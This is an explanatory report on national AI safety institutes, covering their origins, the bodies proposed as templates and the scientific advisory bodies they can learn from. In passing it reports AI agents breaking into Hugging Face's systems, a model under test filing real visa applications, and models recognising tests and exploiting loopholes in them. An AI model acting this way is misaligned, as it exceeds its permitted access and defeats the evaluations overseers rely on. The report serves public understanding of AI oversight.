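# National AI safety institutes: which existing bodies to copy, what to monitor and what such an institute can do

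## What an AI safety institute is and how the first ones began

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence for a government. Its researchers find out what the most capable AI systems can do and how their protections fail, and pass the results to ministers, regulators, companies and other countries. Most institutes cannot license, ban or fine anyone. Britain opened the first in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. By late 2026, nine countries and the European Union had such a body, and Germany had decided to create one.

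AI safety institutes are meant to give governments knowledge of AI that they lack. A few companies build the most advanced AI, and in 2023 they did most of the testing themselves, where no government could check the results. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, took charge of the British taskforce that later became the institute in June 2023. The department responsible for AI policy then had roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. Hogarth gave that figure in the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), a first progress report that also served as a job advertisement.

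### Four basic terms

A **frontier model** is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so the models that qualify change with every generation. It also includes narrower systems that could do comparable harm.

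An **evaluation** is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what an attacker can make it do. Testers might count how many hacking tasks a model completes, watch whether it deceives its operators, or try to talk it into giving forbidden help. The British government's founding paper for its institute says that evaluations are not pass/fail tests and do not set conditions for release. The institute therefore started with a weaker version of evaluation than other writers expect, in which a result triggers an action fixed in advance.

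A **safeguard** is a measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they run filters that block dangerous answers.

An **open-weight model** is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, are available for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall it, and a skilled user can retrain it to remove the safeguards. If an institute's tests break the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can repair them, even after release. With an open-weight model, a warning after release comes too late to stop copies from spreading, though it can still help a government know what to prepare for.

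### What sets an institute apart

The most useful early description is *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). It found that the institutes were all governmental and technical, and that they all concentrated on the safety of advanced AI, leaving the rest of AI policy to others. None had regulatory powers.

That last point separates an institute from a regulator, which can set binding requirements and enforce them. If an institute finds a dangerous capability, the model can still go on sale unless the company or a minister decides otherwise. When the oldest institute was eleven months old, Araujo and colleagues thought this lack of power had helped, because it spared the institutes political fights and heavy procedure. The European Union's AI Office tests general-purpose models and takes part in meetings of the institutes, but it also enforces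 the EU's AI Act, and can demand documents from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

A company's own safety team may run the same tests as an institute, often earlier and with deeper access to the model. But the team works for the firm that profits from the release, and outsiders have to take its results on trust. Hogarth complained that companies were "marking their own homework". The governments at Bletchley still gave developers the main responsibility for testing, so an institute checks their work rather than replacing it.

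University centres choose their own questions and publish freely, but they rarely get access to unreleased models. A national institute can also be part of a university, as Singapore's is at Nanyang Technological University.

Non-profit evaluators are the organisations most similar to AI safety institutes. Before any institute existed, one of them, ARC Evals, tested unreleased systems for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether the systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Araujo and colleagues suggested that companies are more likely to give a government institute access to their models, because they risk stricter rules if they refuse, and that such an institute can draw on sensitive information from other agencies. The first advantage lasts only as long as the threat of legislation is believable. The second is more durable, since a serious test of whether a model helps with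 chemical weapons needs people who know which steps are hard, and much of that knowledge is secret.

### From taskforce to institute in Britain

The British institute began as a programme for building and using AI. On 24 April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce. Foundation models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, are trained on huge volumes of data and can be used for many tasks. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, ministers promised "sovereign" national capability, broad adoption and pilots in public services. Safety mattered too, largely because businesses and the public would not adopt systems they distrusted.

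The body's emphasis shifted over the summer, and on 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), they said the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. Hogarth described it as "a start-up inside government", although ordinary Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules still applied to it. Its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. By Hogarth's count, the team's combined experience at the frontier of AI grew from three years to more than fifty in eleven weeks. This measure is generous, since ten researchers with five years each would reach fifty, but it gives an idea of how little experience the state had started with.

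On 2 November 2023, the second day of an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. The taskforce had begun a little over six months earlier as a programme for adopting AI, with a safety strand. The new institute kept the research and evaluations but had no duty to promote adoption. The department kept the taskforce's other jobs, which were finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening British capability.

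On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the body would take its fourth name, the AI Security Institute, and keep the abbreviation AISI. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images with AI. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", but the government also ruled out a focus on bias, one of the institute's original subjects.

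### The founding paper

Those original subjects appear in the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which ministers presented to Parliament at the launch. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI advanced quickly or in ways that nobody had foreseen. This is an unusual aim for a safety body, because a government can meet it without making any system safer, so long as it learns early what is coming. The institute was to pursue this mission through three functions.

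*Evaluations.* The government planned early tests in four areas:

- misuse, such as help with cybercrime, biological or chemical weapons, and disinformation;
- effects on society, among them manipulation, psychological harm, bias and damage to democratic institutions;
- the strength of safeguards and of the security around a model;
- loss of control, meaning a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt when people try to intervene.

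Some tests of social effects would take place after release, because they need data on how people use a system and reports of what has gone wrong. The government acknowledged that evaluations might miss the full extent of a model's abilities and might not show that safeguards work. The institute would therefore never declare a system "safe", and it would not be responsible for decisions to release one. This caution makes sense because testers can confirm a dangerous ability by finding it, but if they find none, they may not have tried hard enough.

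*Foundational research.* Evaluations alone could not make AI safe, so the institute would also do research that industry and universities were neglecting. The plans included secure ways to test models with sensitive data, new approaches to building safer AI, and better evaluation methods, such as ways to stop testers from underestimating a system.

*Information exchange.* Competition law and trade secrets limit what rival companies can tell one another, and companies had few clear channels for sharing information with a government. The institute offered to act as a trusted intermediary for voluntary exchanges. The government also suggested a process for academics and the public to report harms from AI systems already in use. It made the institute the secretariat for an international review of the science, chaired by Bengio and now called the *International AI Safety Report*.

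All three functions depended on access to the companies' models. The leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce "priority access", and the government wrote that it would seek the same for the institute, though it had no legal power to require it.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the first wave

The Bletchley summit produced two agreements between different groups. On the first day, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in issuing the declaration on frontier risks, which promised to develop public-sector capability and support a network of scientific research. On the second day, ten countries and the EU, without China, agreed with developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to collaborate on testing the next generation of models (UK government, 2023).

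The same ten countries and the EU met again at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they commended the creation of public or government-backed institutes and said they shared an ambition to link them. This might include using common test methods, exchanging information about models and monitoring incidents, but the statement was not binding. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in November 2024.

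By then the model had spread, and Araujo and colleagues described a "first wave" of institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan. All three focused on evaluations and also did some mix of research, standards and cooperation. Britain's institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, and was the only one that had published substantial test results. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had $10 million and around a dozen staff, and leaned towards guidelines. Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to use other institutes' methods.

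The study was meant as a snapshot of October 2024. It counted four more similar bodies, in the EU, Singapore, Canada and France, but said it was too early to tell whether the last three were of the same type. It left out the Chinese AI Safety Network because it found little evidence of government involvement. It also foresaw a possible second wave of institutes that would give innovation and the benefits of AI as much weight as safety.

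### Who has an institute in late 2026

| Jurisdiction | Body | Start | Where it sits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023 | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly CAISI | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency |
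| European Union | AI Office (also a regulator) | 2024 | European Commission |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, formerly the Digital Trust Centre | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Department for innovation and science |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |
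| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, with partner universities |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | January 2025 | National body; the state metrology laboratory takes part |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources |

*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal decision to 8 June 2026.

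The American body has changed the most since its founding. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its name changed again in October 2026, when, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, the federal government was replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The centre's published assessments still carry the abbreviation CAISI, including one of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre still tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks through voluntary agreements with developers. It is also charged with assessing adversaries' systems and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American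 technology abroad. The centre still fits the definition of an AI safety institute because it is a public technical body that tests advanced AI and cannot compel anyone, but the British founders did not give their institute a similar advocacy role.

In December 2025 the international network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Membership does not reliably show who has an institute. Kenya joined without announcing details of an institute of its own, while India has an institute but is not listed. Germany and Italy signed the statement in Seoul but are not listed either.

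## Existing bodies that have been proposed as models

The first two AI safety institutes drew on older bodies. Britain modelled its institute on its Vaccine Taskforce, and the United States put its institute inside a standards agency. Others have proposed copying a national laboratory, an accident investigator, a medicines regulator or car crash tests, and Germany decided to copy the British institute. All of these models involve practical work such as testing or investigating, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and other advisory bodies assess evidence produced by others.

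Four questions help to show where each analogy holds:

- Is there an agreed measure of harm? Without one, testers cannot say how bad a result is.
- Can the body demand information? If it cannot, the companies choose what it sees.
- Does the product stay the same after testing? If it changes, the result may no longer apply.
- Can anyone recall the product? If so, a late warning can still do some good.

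Most AI safety institutes have no agreed measure of harm and no power to demand information. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), no rule in Britain requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release.

### The Vaccine Taskforce

In 2020 the British government set up the Vaccine Taskforce to secure Covid-19 vaccines and chose a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, to lead it. Three years later, in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government promised the new body "the same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, so that its chair could take decisions quickly. Like Bingham, Hogarth came from business. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

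This part of the template worked well for the taskforce, which soon had experienced researchers and the companies' promise of early access to their models. Choosing a leader from outside government also created a potential conflict of interest, because Hogarth had investments in the industry and agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

But the Vaccine Taskforce had a much clearer job. It had to obtain a product and had the money to buy it, and a buyer can write demands for information into a contract. A separate regulator with legal powers decided whether each vaccine was safe and effective. Moving quickly let the AI taskforce ask its questions sooner, but it had only the companies' promise to rely on for answers, and no regulator stood ready to act on what it found.

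Other countries may also find the British version hard to copy. In *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (2023), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that Britain had unusual influence over AI because of its universities, DeepMind's headquarters and its position between the United States and the EU. A government without these advantages can still give its institute direct access to the prime minister, but it may get less cooperation from AI companies.

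### A national laboratory

In 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's policy organisation, proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test advanced AI and look for ways to understand and control it. The organisation argued that a regulator would need its own researchers because nobody yet had a theory of how these models behave, and people kept discovering new abilities in models already in use. Sentinel was to become the "brain" of a British regulator and later of an international one.

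Sentinel would also have advised governments on future AI developments, for example by judging whether superintelligent systems were likely within two years. If they were, it could have helped coordinate a slowdown. It would also have funded research into kinds of AI that companies neglect because they are harder to sell.

The Blair institute said Sentinel would need a great deal of money, a technical expert in charge, strong security against leaks, and the same freedom from ordinary bureaucracy as ARIA, the British agency that funds high-risk research. It noted that DeepMind had spent about £1 billion a year before its merger with Google, and argued that the government should not fund a laboratory unless it could make it globally relevant. The taskforce's initial £100 million was a tenth of DeepMind's annual spending. These costs are an argument against a small country building a general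 laboratory, although it might still afford one that specialises in a single risk.

There is no agreed measure of harm, and a laboratory can do more about this than most of the other templates because its scientists can develop one. Its permanent staff can also retest a model whenever it changes. The analogy is weaker on access, because a physics laboratory usually owns the machines its scientists use, whereas companies own the models that matter most to an AI laboratory. The Blair institute suggested that companies might pledge to hand over code and other details, or might be required to by law. It also suggested that participating governments could refuse to buy the most capable models unless the developers had first run Sentinel's evaluations. This last idea is useful for any institute without legal powers, since a government can set conditions as a customer without first creating a regulator.

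### A standards and measurement body

NIST develops measurement methods and writes standards and guidelines for industry. The US government placed its AI institute there, in a body with long experience of technical work with companies and no role in punishing them. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) argued in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that this sort of work could benefit India commercially, because national testing capacity could help to counter burdensome regulation and make it easier for companies to operate across international markets. They expected the private sector to support it.

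AI testing needs common standards. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, noted that developers run their own evaluations without a standard approach to quality or consistency. If two teams test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, they may get different results because one gave the model better tools or more time. A standards body can specify how to run the test and what to report. Testers can then use the same method on later models, though they need to test each new version.

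However, a standard for measuring an ordinary product usually starts from a quantity that people can already define, such as weight or electrical current. Nobody has an equivalent unit for dangerous advice or a tendency to deceive. Standards also have little effect until a law, a contract or a large customer requires companies to follow them. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for handling incidents, including those that occur during model training, but the practices are voluntary (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

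### An accident investigator

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has become a popular model since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported on experts who wanted a new federal agency to investigate such events. In November, members of both parties in Congress proposed a review board, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

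The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another. Federal law lets its investigators inspect wreckage and subpoena records but not order changes, which is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

The NTSB cannot impose its recommendations, and a accident near Washington's Reagan National Airport in January 2025 showed how much this can matter. An airliner and an army helicopter collided, killing 67 people. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require more aircraft to carry ADS-B In, a receiver that shows pilots the position and speed of nearby traffic. It had already urged the same change after a mid-air collision in Alaska in 2019. The Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation* reports that the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy,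 told senators the accident would not have happened if the airliner had carried the receiver. Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* describes the board publicly lobbying lawmakers because it could not make the changes itself.

There is good reason to separate investigation from regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on work by the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis, who wants AI incident reporting to follow aviation and separate reports from liability. When the same people operate, regulate and investigate, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can work without enforcement powers because it has a legal right to evidence and works alongside a regulator. Most AI safety institutes have no such right and no regulator to work alongside.

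Investigations of AI incidents have so far depended largely on what companies would allow. After the Hugging Face breach, two people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Pacifici, 2026) shows that OpenAI could redact the results, although the investigators said where it had removed anything important to their conclusions. Dozens of members of Congress also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that both companies had answered only in part.

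The existing laws did not fill the gap. GovAI's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, September 2026) reports that California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, providers investigate their own incidents, and those who supply AI systems have no specific duty to report what they find. The Act also created a panel of independent scientists, which can raise concerns but, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), cannot itself compel access or require action.

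AI also lacks an obvious equivalent of a plane crash. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposed a way to decide what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, its developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable danger. Any later event that weakened a claim in that argument would be an incident, even if nobody was harmed. For example, the developer might claim that its model cannot help someone with technical skills but no security training find and exploit software flaws. If such a person then did so with the model's help, the developer would have to report it within 24 hours.

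Ortega's government agency could inspect the model and its documentation, help contain the damage and require all relevant developers to fix the weakness. It would combine the NTSB's work with some of the FAA's powers. The drawback is that the companies write the claims, so a developer that claimed very little would have few incidents to report. The agency would therefore need to be able to reject a vague case.

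Ortega also limited the proposal to models already in public use, which now looks too narrow. Hoefer described how, in May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real US government website after a practice form failed to load. The State Department processed none of them. Kara's brief proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to training, testing and internal use. It would also require developers to keep specified data and require independent investigations of the most serious cases. Preserving data matters more in AI than in aviation because a company can update its model before an investigator arrives.

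### A medicines regulator

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it has to run trials and convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Several people have proposed a similar rule for AI. In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers might need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. They cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the AI industry, collected their proposal and others.

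In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which companies would release frontier models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". The order that followed in June set up a formally voluntary process. The Cato Institute (2026) noted that the order's text rules out reading it as a licensing regime.

A great advantage of requiring approval before sale is that companies must produce evidence. In the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak cited the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who has written that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Fines, by contrast, are often treated by large technology firms as an ordinary cost. Unlike a medicines regulator, which can wait for companies to bring test results,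 an AI safety institute has to ask for them.

The analogy with drug approval is difficult partly because the regulated product is hard to define, as Carpenter and Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?*. A regulator might approve the underlying model, a retrained version or an application that gives the model new tools. They also pointed out that nobody can attach reliable probabilities to the harms, and that the harms could spread. A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, but a criminal can use a model to harm people who have never used it.

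For these reasons, approval works better for a particular use than for a general model. For example, a hospital can compare an AI system's reading of an X-ray with a confirmed diagnosis. In its earlier work on the FDA, the AI Now Institute (2024) argued that testers may never be able to list in advance all the harms a base model might cause. It suggested that financial regulators, who deal with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide for base models. It still wanted developers to document these models so that others could evaluate the applications built on them.

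The FDA has not solved the problem of products that change. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper with 26 questions about medical devices that use generative AI. It asked what to do when nobody can fully specify later changes during testing. According to DHInsights, it also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The FDA has strong legal powers and deals with narrow medical uses, so a regulator of general-purpose models should expect more difficulty.

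Opponents worry more about delay and politics. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that many models last only 10 to 15 months, and that a delay would hold up beneficial uses such as finding security flaws. This is a strong argument against a review that takes years, but a weaker one against a review of a few weeks. The Cato Institute argued that officials could use approvals to punish companies they disliked, which would be especially serious for a product that produces speech. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but not remove it.

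### Crash-test ratings

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates films, games and technology for families, launched its Youth AI Safety Institute on 5 May 2026. A week later it presented the institute at the Danish Parliament, with Save the Children Denmark and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager as co-hosts. The launch announcement (Common Sense Media, 2026) compared the institute's work to the independent crash tests that show buyers which cars are safe and push manufacturers to improve them. *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the institute has an annual budget of $20 million, twice what the US government's institute had in 2024.

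Common Sense Media's *AI products need a key benchmark* describes a method that begins with standards written by specialists in child development and mental health. Human testers then hold long, realistic conversations with a product and try to make it fail, and automated tests later repeat this on a larger scale. An earlier assessment of this kind, by the organisation and a Stanford laboratory, found that leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, often missed signs of mental illness that young users revealed gradually, and tended to suggest physical causes instead.

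Crash testers can buy a car and test it without the manufacturer's permission, and the same is true of a chatbot that is already on sale. But a chatbot test is hard to make repeatable. A car hits the same barrier at the same speed each time, and instruments in a dummy record the forces, but two conversations with a chatbot can go very differently. A CNN report republished by the broadcaster KRDO called rating AI safety far trickier. Hajdari, in *Margrethe Vestager backs new AI Safety Institute for children*, also questioned whether anyone can meaningfully crash-test products that companies update all the time. A rating would at least need to show the date and version of the test and expire after a major update.

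Another concern is that the youth institute gets part of its funding from Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest. It says that it alone controls its results, and it bars current employees of its funders from its board of advisers. A publicly funded national institute can avoid depending on such funders.

Ratings also work best when the buyer wants to avoid the harm. Parents will probably choose the chatbot rated safest for their children, but a criminal may use the ratings to find the one with the weakest safeguards. A national institute could therefore publish scores for child safety while withholding some of its results on weapons or hacking.

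### CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency

The Blair institute hoped that Sentinel would grow into something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and then support an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Both meet needs that a single government does not have. CERN lets countries share the cost of equipment that few could afford alone, and the IAEA checks that states keep their nuclear commitments. Its inspectors depend on agreements between states, which a national institute cannot create.

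Domestic nuclear safety is a closer match. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that recent work on domestic AI safety draws on the nuclear industry's safety culture and incident-reporting systems.

### Open-weight models as the hard case

The four questions have unusual answers for an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2. There is no agreed measure of harm for any frontier model, but with an open-weight model testers also need to find out what it can do after users have retrained it.

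Information is easier to get because an institute can download the model and examine its internals without asking anyone. But the weights do not show what problems the developer found in its own tests, and nobody has a complete record of how people use their copies.

The original file of an open-weight model also stays the same, so another team can repeat a test years later. In this respect, an open-weight model suits a standards body better than a chatbot that changes every month. But users can publish modified versions, to which the original result may not apply.

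Nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described a bill that would let the US Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow dangerous models, but such an order could not reach those copies. A medicines regulator would have to act before release, and it would have little power over a developer in another country. An accident investigator could run the same model again, but might never find out who had used it or obtain the records of what they did.

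Speed and technical skill matter most when the main concern is open-weight models. If an institute can test such a model within days of its release, it can warn hospitals, banks and power companies about the attacks the model makes easier. A government that mainly fears open-weight models should therefore pay for its own testers before it spends years creating a system of approvals.

A government can combine several templates, but its main aim should decide where it starts.

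| Government's main aim | Best template | What to copy | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build expertise within months | Vaccine Taskforce | Outside leader, delegated authority, direct line to the prime minister | A permanent home and someone to act on the findings |
| Learn how to understand and control advanced AI | National laboratory, such as Sentinel | Long-term research, technical leadership, strong security | A large budget and access to unreleased models |
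| Make test results comparable | Standards body, such as NIST | Shared methods and rules for reporting | A law, contract or customer that requires the tests |
| Learn from failures and near misses | Accident investigator, such as the NTSB | Legal right to evidence, independence from the regulator, public findings | Preserved data and a regulator that can order changes |
| Keep dangerous products off the market | Medicines regulator, such as the FDA | Evidence from the company before sale | Legislation and a clear definition of the product |
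| Help families and businesses choose | Crash-test ratings | Tests of products as customers receive them, with public scores | Retesting after updates and independent funding |
| Prepare for dangerous open-weight models | National laboratory with the Vaccine Taskforce's speed | In-house tests within days of release | Public services and companies that can act on a warning |
| Share research costs with other countries | CERN | Joint funding and facilities | An international agreement |
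| Check that other countries keep their promises | IAEA | Inspections by an international body | A treaty that allows them |

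## How an institute compares with scientific advisory bodies

Scientific advisory bodies such as the IPCC assess evidence and leave decisions to governments or parliaments. Governments have used them for decades, and since 2023 they have set up two for AI. An institute can learn from their rules because it will also have experts who disagree and ministers who may ignore its advice.

### The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change

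Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the IPCC in 1988. It has 195 member governments and does no research of its own.

An IPCC report begins with an outline, which experts draft and governments approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose from the nominees. The authors, who work unpaid, assess the published literature and send a first draft to other experts for review. Experts and governments review the second draft, and review editors check that the authors have considered every comment. For the 2021 volume on the physical science of climate change, 234 authors cited about 14,000 papers and received more than 78,000 comments.

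Government delegates then meet the authors and go through the summary for policymakers until they agree on every line. The authors can refuse wording that the full report does not support, and the delegates cannot rewrite its chapters. This agreement makes it hard for governments to disown the summary later, but requiring it lets a few of them delay or weaken a sentence that most would accept. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) called this summary the IPCC's "sharpest independence problem".

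The IPCC's process is also slow. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, who once represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that a cycle of reports takes six to seven years and that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. The IPCC is also slow to review its own procedures. A March 2026 IPCC document noted that a review due in 2020 had been delayed and that the next should have taken place in 2025. When delegations discussed the matter, some said that nothing serious needed review.

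### The US Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to have its own source of technical advice. Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society. Several European parliaments later set up similar offices, some of which also consult ordinary citizens.

A study usually began when the chair of a congressional committee asked for one. A board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party, decided whether to go ahead. The office's staff then assembled a panel of experts and interested groups, commissioned papers, held workshops and sent a draft to outside reviewers. After the board authorised release, the office published a report that compared policy options without recommending one. A full study often took more than a year. The office published about 750 reports and papers in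 total.

The Technology Assessment Act allowed the board to subpoena witnesses and documents but barred the office from running laboratories or test facilities. Its staff could therefore examine claims about a technology but could not test them themselves.

Secrecy also limited what the office could publish. Its 1988 report on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American shield against missiles, appeared without several chapters because the office and the Defense Department could not agree on an unclassified version. An AI safety institute may have this problem with both the state secrets and the company secrets it handles.

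In 1995 a new Republican majority cut Congress's own spending and stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. Critics had complained that its studies came too late for the votes they were meant to inform. Congress never repealed the Technology Assessment Act, so the office kept its legal basis after losing its money and staff.

### The UK Climate Change Committee

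The Climate Change Act 2008 requires the British government to set carbon budgets about 12 years ahead. Each budget caps the country's emissions over a five-year period. The Act also created the Climate Change Committee to advise on the budgets. The UK and devolved governments appoint its chair and five to eight members, and a permanent staff supports the committee.

To advise on a budget, the committee gathers evidence, models ways of cutting emissions and publishes a recommended level. Ministers can propose a different level, but they must publish their reasons, and Parliament must approve the budget. The committee also reports to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must respond to its points by 15 October. The Act lets ministers give the committee guidance on its work but not on the content of its advice.

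Ministers set each of the first six carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended. The duty to explain may have helped, although climate policy also had support from all the main parties at the time. The duty does not make ministers carry out the advice, and the committee has often found that their policies would not meet the budgets. The duty would also end if Parliament repealed the Act, as the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised in October 2025 to do.

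### SAGE

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) gives British ministers scientific advice in a crisis. It has no statute and no permanent members. When the government activates the group, its chief scientific adviser chooses experts suited to the emergency. Ministers and officials send questions, and smaller groups of specialists prepare papers, sometimes overnight. The experts then agree on a joint view and say how confident they are in it. The chief scientific adviser takes that view to ministers.

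SAGE met more than 100 times during the Covid-19 pandemic. At first the government did not publish the participants' names or the minutes. In May 2020 a former chief scientific adviser, David King, set up a rival group, Independent SAGE, which held public meetings. The government began publishing SAGE's minutes regularly at the end of that month.

On 21 September 2020, SAGE listed a short lockdown among measures for ministers to consider introducing at once. Ministers chose weaker measures, and the public learned of the advice only on 12 October, when the government released the minutes. A national lockdown in England began on 5 November. Ministers also had to weigh economic and social harm, but no rule required them to explain publicly why they had not followed the advice.

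### The International AI Safety Report

The British government appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair the report that countries had agreed on at the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set out the rules for the first edition. The chair appoints the writers and makes the final decision on the report's scope and wording. Governments nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but cannot block them. Members who still disagree with a near-final version can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The report makes no policy recommendations.

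The second and latest full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026. More than 30 people wrote it. Specialists reviewed early drafts, and a combined draft then went to the advisory panel, senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the reviewers. The advisory panel had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States.

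This edition covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI, partly to avoid repeating the work of a new UN panel. It no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects. Its finding that testing before release has become less reliable matters directly to AI safety institutes. Models more often recognise that they are in a test or exploit loopholes in it, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

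The British institute shares the report's secretariat with Mila, a Canadian research institute Bengio founded. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, had pointed to the report's narrow scope, limited set of stakeholders and short initial mandate. The UK government (2025) agreed with other countries to keep providing the secretariat until a long-term international home was found. The report's writers have full discretion over its content, but a government that distrusts Britain may still object to the arrangement.

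### The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

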